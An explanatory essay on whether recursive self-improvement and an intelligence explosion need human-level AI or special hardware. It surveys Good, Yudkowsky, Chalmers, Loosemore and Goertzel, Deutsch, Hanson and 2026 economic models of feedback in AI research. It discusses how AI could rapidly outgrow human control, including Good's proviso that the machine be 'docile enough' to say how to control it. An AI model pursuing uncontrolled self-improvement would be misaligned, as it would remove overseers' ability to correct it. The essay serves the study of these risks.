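# Does recursive self-improvement require human-level AI or special hardware?

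## The claim, its history and the terms it needs

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help design better AI systems, which then contribute more to designing the next ones. Humans may still do part of the work. If this process took AI rapidly from about human level to far beyond it, that would be an intelligence explosion, a phrase from the mathematician I. J. Good.

Writers disagree about what would start recursive self-improvement. Some hold that nothing dramatic will happen until a machine matches the best human researchers and understands its own design. Others expect the process to begin well below that level. Some think it would require a quantum computer (a machine that uses quantum states to solve only some problems much faster than ordinary computers), and others think it cannot become a runaway process on any hardware.

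### Good's argument

Good came back to the idea several times. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), an IBM research lecture, he said that people could use a good enough machine to design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he spelled out the steps. People would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they could then probably build the equivalent of a human baby, and for a small percentage more, a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it "its own construction", and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Science would then advance far faster than ever before, which is what he meant by "explosive". Good admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he would have bet against one,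 and he guessed 1978 as the date.

A widely quoted version of the claim comes from Good (1965). *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. An intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is "docile enough" to tell people how to control it. Many later quotations omit this condition, but Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes it.

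Good's machine starts out far above every human, so his argument, read strictly, doesn't apply to a machine that merely equals us. His argument also has a gap, despite the word "unquestionably". If a machine can design a better machine, then a better machine can exist, but it doesn't follow how much better the one after that will be. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good only implies the repetition, in which one AI system creates a second, which creates a third, and so on. If each system adds half as much improvement as the one before, the machines keep improving forever, but their total gain never exceeds twice the first step.

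Good was wrong about when the machine would arrive. Besides predicting 1978, he thought it "more probable than not" that it would arrive within the twentieth century (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). He also expected the machine to have "vast artificial neural circuitry" and thought it would have to be "ultraparallel", carrying out a huge number of operations at once. Both phrases fit the AI systems of 2026 reasonably well.

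### From seed AI to a list of bottlenecks

Ord traces the term "recursive self-improvement" to a 2001 work by Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who also coined "seed AI". Yudkowsky's announcement of an early design paper, preserved as the Foresight Institute's *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, describes a seed AI as one that can "understand and rewrite its own source code". The entry *Seed AI* on LessWrong, a discussion site, describes a program that starts with minimal intelligence and reaches human level, and perhaps passes it, by rewriting itself many times.

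Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, put the starting point for recursive self-improvement far below human level, whereas Good had put it far above. He contrasted AI development with evolution. Natural selection has no foresight, and it assembled most of the human brain before there was any general intelligence to help. In an AI project, however, any intelligence the system has, "no matter how primitive", becomes a tool for building more of it.

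In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who were both trying to build human-level AI, placed the required level of intelligence in between. They wrote that an explosion had "one absolute prerequisite", an AI "smart enough to understand its own design". The system had to be able to work at an AI laboratory and compete with the best people there, so the intelligence of a household servant would not be enough. They remarked that such a system could be called a "seed AGI", which is confusing because their requirement is far higher than Yudkowsky's.

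Most of their essay is a reply to Anders Sandberg, a futurist who had asked an email list what limits how fast intelligence can amplify itself. Sandberg suggested seven possible limits: economic growth rate, investment availability, gathering of empirical information, software complexity, hardware demand relative to supply, bandwidth (how much data can move between or within systems at once), and speed-of-light delays. Loosemore and Goertzel went through the list, added the worry that human-level intelligence might require quantum computing, and concluded that none of these was likely to prevent an intelligence explosion.

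Sandberg had asked how fast an intelligence explosion would be, but Loosemore and Goertzel were answering whether one could happen. A bottleneck can slow a process greatly without stopping it. They could set this aside because they defined an explosion broadly, as a rise to somewhere between 100 and 1,000 times human intelligence, measured loosely by the rate of scientific discovery. They would have called even a century-long climb to that level "an explosion of sorts", though recent authors would not.

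### The prospect in 2026

Twenty-two researchers published a paper on the same possibility on September 28, 2026, through a programme at the University of Cambridge. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. The researchers include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work laid much of the groundwork for present-day AI, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the economist Anton Korinek and the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity.

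They find that the preliminary evidence, some of it mixed or indirect, makes an explosion possible. They do not predict one, but they want governments to prepare. They describe a feedback loop in which AI systems, as they get better and faster at AI research, enlarge the research workforce, which then builds better AI systems.

They also list four frictions that work against this: diminishing returns as the easy ideas run out, limits on computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take a long time regardless, such as training a large model. Unlike Sandberg's 2011 list, theirs omits bandwidth and the speed of light, though both include hardware and slow experiments. Diminishing returns, which had no entry of its own in 2011, now comes first.

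Chan and colleagues also judge that the loop is not yet strong enough for an explosion driven by software. That would require at least self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips, and the productivity gains inside AI companies have not reached that threshold. Some of the signatories expect much more progress soon. Lermen (2026) collects their forecasts, cautioning that they come from commercial laboratories. Pachocki predicted an automated research intern by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028, and Clark gave a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. OpenAI announced its "research intern" in September 2026, on schedule by its own definition of one.

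Some informed people are not convinced that any of this leads to a runaway. In an Associated Press article that Fortune ran as *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said that a kind of recursive self-improvement has been going on for years, because researchers use one generation of models to write code for the next. He said attempts to have models train and improve new systems had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, replied that the companies are now much closer to such leaps. The two largely agree about what has happened so far but disagree about whether more of the same will eventually lead to something different.

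Part of the disagreement is about definitions. According to the same article, some AI companies call any feedback from AI into the improvement of models recursive self-improvement, while others reserve the term for a fully autonomous process. Ord uses it very widely, covering everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, whether the gains fizzle out or lead to an explosion. In that wide sense, recursive self-improvement is happening in 2026, and only the explosion is in dispute. An explosion also doesn't have to be infinite. In some mathematical models, capability reaches infinity at a finite date, which is called singular growth, but Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this in reality.

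### What there is to improve

Yudkowsky's picture of a program rewriting its own source code fits present-day AI badly, because an AI system's abilities come from training rather than from code that programmers write by hand. Programmers write the training code, which sets up a neural network (in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights) and a procedure for adjusting the weights. The weights start out more or less random. The code runs data, at first mostly text, through the network, which predicts each next fragment of text. After every batch, the code nudges each weight in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Thousands of chips repeat this for weeks or months. In a later phase, the system attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and the code strengthens whatever led to successful attempts.

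Training an AI system produces a file of weights. The weights hold nearly all of the system's ability, but nobody can read them the way they can read the much smaller training code. So an AI system that "improves itself" today mostly does what human researchers do, which is to work on how a successor will be trained. Ord's definition covers both this case and that of a system improving its own files.

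Chan and colleagues count a laboratory's data, algorithms, code and working processes as software. A software advance might therefore be a better way to generate practice problems, a more efficient way to run a finished model, better management of research, or an entirely new approach to AI. Hardware advances provide more or better chips. Ord mentions some early software advances in which AI systems found better procedures for adjusting the weights and a faster way to multiply matrices, the operation that makes up most of a neural network's arithmetic.

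Software improvements also take effect faster. A company can use a better model for research almost immediately, whereas new chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction. The generation time is the length of one round, from an AI system to the successor it helped build.

### Compute and algorithmic efficiency

Compute is the amount of calculation available. AI companies use it in three ways. Training compute is used to make a model, inference compute to run it, and experimental compute to test research ideas, for instance by training many small models to see which changes help. All three use the same chips, so a company that runs more AI systems as researchers has less compute left for testing their ideas.

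The size of the automated workforce depends on inference compute, and Chan and colleagues estimate how large it could be. Models produce text in tokens, fragments about the size of a short word, and OpenAI alone can generate on the order of 10 trillion a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which they treat as a researcher's working day. Dividing OpenAI's daily output by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, the estimate runs from 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people the leading companies employ. It assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's models, and it leaves out the compute those researchers would need for experiments.

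Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute it takes to reach a given level of capability, and it rises as methods improve. Chan and colleagues adopt an estimate that software progress alone doubles training efficiency about every four and a half months. At that rate, training a model of fixed ability takes one sixteenth of the compute after a year and a half. The price of running a model that reaches a fixed score on a test has also fallen, by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the test, partly because of better chips.

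Efficiency gains in inference and training contribute to recursive self-improvement in different ways. More efficient inference lets the same chips run more AI workers, while more efficient training lets them train a more capable worker. Counting the extra workers is much easier than estimating how many of them one more capable worker is worth.

### Questions that come apart

"Human-level AI would set off an explosion" combines several claims, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

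Whether recursive self-improvement needs human-level AI is a separate question from whether human-level AI is enough to start it. Human-level AI isn't needed if a system that is bad at most jobs can still find ways to shorten the next training run. It may also not be enough. A machine as good as a top AI researcher that takes up a whole supercomputer would add one colleague to the thousands already at work, and very little would change until copies became cheap, fast or better than the people. The answer also depends on which humans "human-level" refers to. Loosemore and Goertzel meant the best researchers. Most people could not improve an AI system if they tried, so a machine equal to an average person in every respect would add little to a laboratory.

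Self-understanding is a further condition, and the term "self-improvement" does not imply it. Much AI research consists of changing how a model is built or trained, measuring the result and keeping what works, with only a vague idea of what the weights are doing. Similarly, farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. This sort of improvement may run out early, and further progress may then require deeper understanding, but that needs to be shown.

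A substrate is the physical system that carries out a computation, such as silicon chips, neurons or quantum devices. If intelligence needed a quantum substrate, no number of ordinary chips would be a practical replacement. If it needed more ordinary chips than anyone now owns, the obstacle would be money and construction time. The quantum objection is usually about the human brain, and therefore about whether silicon can reach human-level intelligence. It is much weaker if systems below human level can start recursive self-improvement, because those systems already run on silicon. A quantum computer might also speed up some part of AI research without being necessary to any of it.

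## The argument that a self-understanding human-level AI would set off an explosion

Loosemore and Goertzel argued for a conditional claim. They left aside whether anyone could build a human-level AI and asked what would follow once someone had. They didn't number their premises, but the argument needs five:

1. An AI exists that can do AI research as well as the best people.
2. It can understand its own design.
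3. People, or the AI itself, can speed it up and copy it.
4. Faster and more numerous designers produce better AI systems, which are better designers in turn.
5. No bottleneck stops the process early on.

If all five premises hold, AI advances far beyond human level. Most of the essay defends the fifth premise, because Sandberg had asked about bottlenecks. Critics have raised many objections to the other four.

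### Why a household helper is not enough

Loosemore and Goertzel thought a human-level AI would almost automatically understand its own design. They defined AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a machine with every form of intelligence that people have. By the time one exists, they argued, at least some people will understand how to design one, so the machine should understand it too.

Strictly, that argument covers only a machine as able as those particular people. They excluded the household servant for this reason. If it were the best machine available, they expected "just growth as usual", because research would still move at the pace of human thought. In their account, the explosion starts on the day a sufficiently able machine "turns up for work" at a laboratory.

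This exclusion is a little at odds with the premise about speed and copying, since a household helper is as easy to copy as a researcher. The explanation must be that speed and numbers only multiply what a machine can already do, so a million fast copies of a machine that never has a useful idea about AI design would still produce none. That is convincing for a machine that can't program but much less so for one with the skills of a mediocre engineer, and Loosemore and Goertzel don't say where between the two they would draw the line.

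Peter Bishop, a professional futurist, disputed the self-understanding premise in a reply printed with Loosemore and Goertzel's 2012 book chapter, a later version of the essay. He pointed out that people don't understand their own design and might build a human-level AI without understanding its design either. His example was a massively parallel neural network, which is roughly what AI companies went on to build. But his objection weakens the argument less than it first seems to, because the argument requires a machine that can design a better successor, and human researchers already design better models without being able to interpret the weights.

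### How large a rise, and how fast

Loosemore and Goertzel call human-level intelligence 1H and describe an explosion that ends somewhere between 100H and 1,000H. No existing test measures general intelligence that far beyond the human range, but in a 1,000H world, the next thousand years of science and technology might arrive in one year.

They set no deadline for the climb from 1H to 1,000H, which takes about ten doublings. They would count even a century-long climb as an explosion, and that means one doubling every ten years. They also compare a first AGI that needs five years to double its intelligence with one that needs two months. If those rates held, the slower machine would reach 1,000H in fifty years and the faster one in twenty months. They call this a fairly minor difference in the underlying process, but agree that it would matter a great deal to governments trying to adapt.

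At the slow end, a rise of this size doesn't require AI to improve AI. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) starts one argument from the observation that computer speed doubles at regular intervals, which he supposes are two years long. At that rate, a human-level AI that contributed nothing to research, and only moved to new chips as they came out, would think about 1,000 times faster after twenty years. Loosemore and Goertzel have in mind machines that create better machines, but we can't distinguish that case from ordinary hardware progress by their numbers alone.

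Bishop complained that they never define an explosive rate. He added that the only known case of one intelligence creating another (people creating AI, if they succeed) will have taken some 50,000 years. That figure is a poor guide, because nobody was trying to create AI for nearly all of that time.

### Thinking faster and thinking better

An AI could become more capable by running faster, which Loosemore and Goertzel call an increase in clock speed, or by thinking better, which they call depth of thought. They consider depth harder to increase, and possibly subject to limits that nobody understands yet. They treat speed, which is more mundane and more reliable, as a fallback. They argue that the AI can still run faster even if its software proves too complex for it to improve, or if limits on internal bandwidth cap its working memory.

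An AI researcher running at 1,000 times human speed would do 1,000 days of thinking, or about 2.7 years, in one calendar day. Because it wouldn't sleep or take weekends, it would put in 24,000 hours of work in that day, as much as a person working 2,000 hours a year does in twelve years. A thousand such machines would do 12,000 researcher-years of thinking a day. Loosemore and Goertzel give the example of an AI that starts the day with school physics and has invented relativity by the end of it. Einstein took about nine years to get from leaving school to his 1905 paper, which is less than the twelve years of work the AI would do in a day.

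But these are years of thinking only. Einstein drew on decades of other people's experiments, which had run at ordinary speed. A researcher at 1,000 times human speed who starts a three-month training run will wait about 250 years of its own time for the result. Loosemore and Goertzel say their thousand years of science in one year depends on physical experiments not becoming a significant constraint.

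Their estimate of the available speed-up also assumes that the AI starts out at the speed of neurons. They base the estimate on the gap between neurons, which exchange signals roughly once a millisecond, and electronics, which is far quicker. But if the first human-level AI already needs the fastest chips in the world to keep up with a person, its builders will have used up much of that speed-up before the explosion begins.

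Chalmers stipulates that more speed alone is not more intelligence. He counts a thousandfold speed-up as part of a "speed explosion", which could happen with or without an intelligence explosion. The usual argument for a speed explosion, which he traces to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff and quotes from a 1996 article by Yudkowsky, assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by chip designers, and that the designers are AI systems running on the latest chips. The first doubling takes two years. The designers are then twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, speed would become infinite within four years.

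That is singular growth, and Chalmers notes that the laws of physics rule it out. Even without infinite growth, the calculation puts all ten doublings within four years. It assumes that designing a faster chip takes a fixed amount of thought and that making one takes no time. Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete.

Much of the recent economic modelling is also not about greater intelligence. Ord points out that some of these models assume AI researchers about as good as human ones, then let efficiency rise so that the same chips run more and more of them. He calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards it as a lower bound on what could happen, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

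### Chalmers's version

Chalmers defines three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that, "absent defeaters", AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+.

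The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, which is a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve so that it makes more intelligent ones. Having children is a proven way to produce human-level intelligence, but Chalmers points out that it isn't extendible, because getting better at conceiving children doesn't make them more intelligent. Copying a brain into a computer neuron by neuron isn't clearly extendible either, because a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, because people can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

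AI companies have been extending machine learning for years. Extending it doesn't require the AI's help, so Chalmers can start from an average machine, while Loosemore and Goertzel can't. If someone built their household helper, he would expect the builders to go on to make something better. But this reasoning is somewhat circular, because a method counts as extendible only if improving it yields more intelligence. Calling machine learning extendible at human level therefore already assumes that improving it would still yield more intelligence there. Chalmers admits that human intelligence might lie at some kind of limit, but he thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach one.

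The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's argument with the repetition written out. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds and the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its creators, it can build a successor that is 10% more intelligent again, which can do the same. At that rate, AI passes 100 times the starting level after 49 generations and 1,000 times after 73.

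The thesis gives a number of generations but no dates. Seventy-three generations would take about six years at one month each, or 146 years at two years each. To justify "soon after", Chalmers adds that AI+ would run on much faster hardware than the brain, so the argument again relies on the premise about speed.

He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. In favour of the thesis, he observes that Alan Turing and an average person differ fairly little in design ability, yet Turing designed the computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. The example is suggestive, but a single case picked for its spectacular outcome can't establish a proportion.

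Some people doubt that intelligence is one measurable thing. Chalmers offers them a version of the argument that needs only a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and a correlation between that capacity and the ones people care about. The correlation might not hold, since a machine could become extremely good at building AI systems and remain mediocre at ending wars. Reed (2026) makes a similar objection against the AI industry in *The Goodhart Singularity*. He calls the inference from automated AI research to superintelligence in every domain almost the default story of AI progress, and argues that automating the research is not sufficient. Chalmers's answer to this kind of objection is that a brilliant designer needn't have the other abilities itself, as long as it can build systems that do.

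Chalmers uses the term "defeaters" for anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. His examples include disasters, resource shortages, a lack of interest in building successors, and deliberate prevention. He thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, meaning that people or machines could go on but choose not to.

The two versions are therefore open to different objections. Chalmers relies mostly on the proportionality thesis. If it is false, AI might stall a little above human level, and he then argues that a limited rise in intelligence combined with a large rise in speed would have some of the same effects. Loosemore and Goertzel start from speed. Their argument doesn't require ever-deeper thought, but it does require plenty of hardware, and they have to show that nothing will run short. A severe shortage of chips or money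 would refute their argument but not Chalmers's, since he can count the shortage as a defeater. His conclusion would then be of little use for predicting what will happen.

### Deutsch and the billions of minds

The physicist David Deutsch doesn't see why human-level AI should be a turning point. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, an online collection of objections with replies, quotes his book *The Beginning of Infinity*: "we already have billions of humans". On this view, one more mind of the same kind would hardly be noticed.

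Deutsch (2019) also makes a more theoretical argument in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*. He argues that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can do whatever another can. Human brains can therefore think anything that an AGI can, limited only by speed and memory, and technology can equalise both. He calls it "a fallacy" to worry that AGIs will be dangerous because they run on ever better hardware, since the same hardware will speed up human thought.

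The online collection's reply is that digital minds have advantages over people in speed, copying and coordinating goals, even if they are no cleverer.

Deutsch's theory allows for large differences in speed. With enough paper, a person could carry out by hand every operation that a chip performs, but would die long before finishing a second's worth. In Patel's interview, *David Deutsch*, Deutsch accepts limits of this sort and repeats that people could remove them by using the faster technology themselves. Patel doubts that anyone can easily expand the speed and memory of a brain, and he seems to be right. Writing and computers help people to think, but the thinking that remains in the head goes on at the speed of neurons. If the technology that lets people catch up arrived decades after the fast machines, it would be too late to matter here.

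Copying makes the count of "billions" misleading. Very few of those people do AI research, and a newborn takes 25 years to become a researcher. Loosemore and Goertzel regard copying as one of the main mechanisms of an explosion, because an AI that became a world expert could immediately be copied to form a whole community of experts, while people have to develop new geniuses from scratch in every generation. Deutsch is right that each copy needs hardware to run on, but Chan and colleagues estimate that a single company could run millions of copies, far more than the number of human researchers they would join.

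Copies with the same goals can coordinate without having to recruit or persuade one another, and what one learns can pass quickly to the rest. But they will also tend to share blind spots, so a million copies are probably worth much less than a million different people.

Deutsch's argument from prehistory is stronger than his argument from headcount. He argues that for hundreds of thousands of years people could think creatively but produced almost no innovation, because their cultures trained every child to fear new ideas. If he is right, even a large number of human-level minds isn't enough for rapid progress, let alone an explosion. An AI laboratory is very different from a static prehistoric culture, and Deutsch himself says that "we know better now". But his example suggests that some of what people credit to intelligence comes from the institutions around it.

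### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the size of the loop

The economist Robin Hanson objects that improvement comes from a whole economy, not from one inventive machine. He and Yudkowsky argued about this on a blog in late 2008, and their posts make up most of Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is slang for an AI very quickly improving its own capabilities.

Hanson asked how convincing the business plan would have to be for an imaginary company called UberTool, which owns tools that are good for improving one another. The company plans to keep improving them in secret until it can suddenly dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and who led a skilled team that tried it. In 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video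 conferencing and hypertext. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson thought that having the key ideas early wasn't enough, because useful tools also need "thousands of small insights" that build up among a large community of makers and users.

Hanson was still as critical in his book *The Age of Em*. In a passage quoted in Muehlhauser's *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016), he compares the idea of one small team and its AI overtaking the world to "a super-villain comic book plot". He gives fifteen reasons against it, including that the overall architecture of AI systems had made only a modest difference in sixty years of research, that algorithmic progress seems to follow hardware progress, and that a few geniuses don't produce most research progress.

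Yudkowsky thought the Engelbart case lacked the crucial ingredient, recursivity, by which he meant how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. A mouse makes a programmer's work easier but doesn't change the programmer's brain, whereas an AI that improves its own thinking would be changing the thing that does the improving. *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, a summary of one of his 2008 posts, gives his conclusion that such a process should either "flatline" or "FOOM", and that anything resembling human-scale progress is extremely unlikely. In a comment in *What I think if not why*, a reader identifies the weak point, which is that an AI can be able to improve itself without setting off a cascade.

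So far AI has helped with AI research for several years and done neither. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that people still do part of the work, so his prediction hasn't been tested. But AI has taken on more of the work gradually, inside companies with thousands of staff, which looks more like Hanson's account than the story of a small team with a secret.

Hanson also expects explosive growth, but spread across the economy, so his objection is narrower than people often assume. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his forecast that the economy, which now doubles about every fifteen years, will shift to doubling every few months or faster. At one doubling every three months, ten doublings take two and a half years. Economic growth is not the same as growth in intelligence, but if discovery kept pace with output, this would comfortably meet Loosemore and Goertzel's definition of an explosion. They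 also dismissed the idea of a lone inventor, which they called the "Bruce Wayne" scenario, and expected progress to come from teams in close communication.

Hanson has continued to say that it would take something extraordinary for one company to pull away from all the others. In the 2023 essay excerpted in *[Linkpost] What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he says the fear of foom assumes a new way for an AI to improve itself that is far faster than any earlier one and works across a very wide range of tasks and many orders of magnitude. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* argues, in reply to his earlier writings, that an AI doesn't need one master discovery if it can make thousands of ordinary ones quickly, and this reply would apply to the 2023 essay too.

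The reply is consistent with Hanson's picture of how progress happens and differs only on whether it has to be spread out. A company that can run a million AI researchers has a large community of tool builders in its own data centre, but the users are elsewhere. Hanson's argument still has force if most of the small insights come from people trying AI systems in hospitals, banks and factories, because rivals can collect those insights too. It has much less force if they come mainly from experiments inside the laboratory.

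### Money

Economic growth and investment were the first two items on Sandberg's list. Loosemore and Goertzel replied that a working human-level AI would attract all the money it needed. Governments would race one another, as they had during the Apollo programme, and the AI would also earn money in software and finance. They were more worried about the period before such an AI existed. Investment in AGI was "noticeably weak" in 2011, and they admitted it was hard to tell whether it would stay weak, though they didn't believe in a permanent AI winter.

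In a 2016 comment on Muehlhauser's page, J. Storrs Hall predicted that the AI winter would end when AI began to work and people noticed. Money and talent would then pour in, as they did in aviation after the Wright brothers showed their aeroplane in Paris. Better results would attract more money, which is also a feedback loop but doesn't need a machine that improves itself.

Events have proved him right. Investment in AI is strong in 2026, and the boom began before any machine met Loosemore and Goertzel's standard. Their worry about a lack of funding is therefore out of date. So is part of their reassurance, which counted on a flood of new money once the first AGI appeared, because much of that money has already arrived. A rich country can easily multiply a tiny research budget by a hundred, but multiplying present AI spending by even ten would take a noticeable share of the world's output.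 The growth rate of the economy, which they expected to become irrelevant, would then start to matter again.

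## How much each improvement must add to the next

Human-level AI would set off an explosion only if each improvement added more than enough capability to produce the next. Chalmers's proportionality thesis assumes that each improvement is at least as large as the last, whereas in Ord's example each gain is half the previous one. Good's argument is compatible with either. To choose between them, we need to know how strong the feedback is, which economists have recently begun to estimate.

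### Doublings that speed up or slow down

Ord starts from an equation that many modellers use. If A is the capability of AI systems, then

dA/dt = k × A^r

The left-hand side is the speed at which capability rises, and k is a constant. The exponent r describes how much a rise in capability speeds up further improvement. If r is 1, doubling capability doubles the speed, so capability grows exponentially, at a constant percentage rate. If r is below 1, doubling capability less than doubles the speed, and the percentage growth rate falls over time. If r is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and in this equation capability reaches infinity in a finite time, which is called singular growth.

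Small differences in r matter enormously over ten doublings, the thousandfold rise that Loosemore and Goertzel had in mind. If the first doubling takes a year, the equation gives these times:

| r | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | twice as long as the last | 1,023 years |
| 0.5 | 41% longer than the last | 75 years |
| 1 | as long as the last | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 29% less time than the last | 3.3 years |
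| 2 | half as long as the last | just under 2 years |

Capability becomes infinite after 3.4 years if r is 1.5 and after two years if r is 2. Solomonoff's speed explosion is also the r = 2 case, but its first doubling takes two years instead of one.

The value of r may be below 1. A post on the blog of CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton University, compares machine design with chess, where returns diminish. By its calculation, growth would be "barely more than linear" if the speed of improvement rose only with the logarithm of intelligence. The post's author, who has studied the theory of computation, finds it very plausible that machine design is like this. This is a hunch, but it is enough to cast doubt on Good's "unquestionably".

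Measuring r for intelligence is difficult, partly because nobody agrees on the units. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings (the standard measure of playing strength) have risen roughly linearly. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same progress is exponential when measured by a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent. Similarly, Chalmers's "10% more intelligent" has no definite meaning until somebody picks a scale. Economists often avoid the problem by letting A stand for algorithmic efficiency, which is easier to define because it is a ratio between two amounts of compute.

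### When ideas get harder to find

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a model of technological progress with diminishing returns. Ord writes its central equation as

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each one. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises their combined output by only 41%. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of technology halves the percentage growth that the same researchers achieve.

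With a constant number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth gradually slows. Jones suggested that technology had nevertheless grown exponentially because it allowed the population to grow, which supplied more researchers.

AI could supply researchers much faster. If AI systems can do research as well as people, the number of researchers is the available compute multiplied by the efficiency with which the systems use it. When efficiency doubles, the same chips run twice as many researchers. Ord puts this into Jones's equation, with A now standing for efficiency, and the exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β. The exponent exceeds 1 when λ is greater than β, so growth accelerates if the extra researchers speed up progress more than the scarcity of ideas slows it.

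We can also express this as the return to research, which is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency that eventually follows from one percent more research effort. In Jones's model it equals λ/β. One percent more effort raises output by λ percent, and each percent of efficiency gained makes further progress β percent slower, so the two effects balance after a gain of λ/β percent. The loop accelerates if the return is above 1. Some authors call this ratio r as well, which is confusing because it usually differs from the exponent in the growth equation. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, for example, the return to research is 1.2 but the exponent is 1.1. Both pass 1 when λ equals β.

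Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this kind of model to AI in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They suppose that AI systems can fully automate AI research. Companies could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would immediately become much faster. Whether it would then keep accelerating depends on whether the feedback loop outweighs diminishing returns. *The AI explosion might never happen* describes the loop in Davidson's earlier work, in which better software lets the same chips do more, which allows more software research, which produces better software. If each doubling of research effort more than doubles efficiency, each doubling comes sooner than the last.

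Eth and Davidson distinguish a large one-off jump in speed from an accelerating process, two things that are often confused. An accelerating process could start from a modest speed.

The simple condition leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. In Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), including this compute cuts the effective return to about a third of its original value, which brings it below 1. The condition also leaves out improvements in the quality of the researchers, because it counts only how many human-level workers the chips can run.

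### Three factors that must multiply to more than one

A model that includes quality has to connect better algorithms to more capable AI, and more capable AI to faster research. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, decided that the strength of this connection matters more than its name. Its *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) explains that "recursive self-improvement" has too many definitions to be useful as a technical term.

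METR's Tom Cunningham and eight other economists and researchers then built such a model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026). They looked for the point at which the feedback would produce self-sustaining acceleration with no growth in outside inputs. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capability that becomes infinite in finite time, a much stricter definition than Chan and colleagues use.

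Their condition is that three factors, multiplied together, come to more than 1:

| Factor | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort | about 1 |
| Research response | gain in research effort from one more point of AI capability | about 9% |
| Capability response | points of capability gained when algorithmic efficiency grows about 2.7-fold | about 6.5 |

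A "point" is one unit on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. The choice of scale doesn't affect the answer, because a scale with smaller points would raise the capability response and lower the research response by the same factor.

The capability response is the best measured of the three. Researchers at Epoch AI, which publishes the index, compared models' scores with their training compute and found that scores rose 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in compute, or about 4.5 points per doubling. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling training compute, since either one doubles the effective amount of training.

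The return to research is the percentage gain in efficiency that goes with one percent more research effort. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, according to a 2024 estimate. The leading companies' staff and experimental compute have also roughly tripled each year. If research effort and efficiency grow at the same steady rate, the return is 1. That makes AI research look more productive than research in most industries. In fields from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort.

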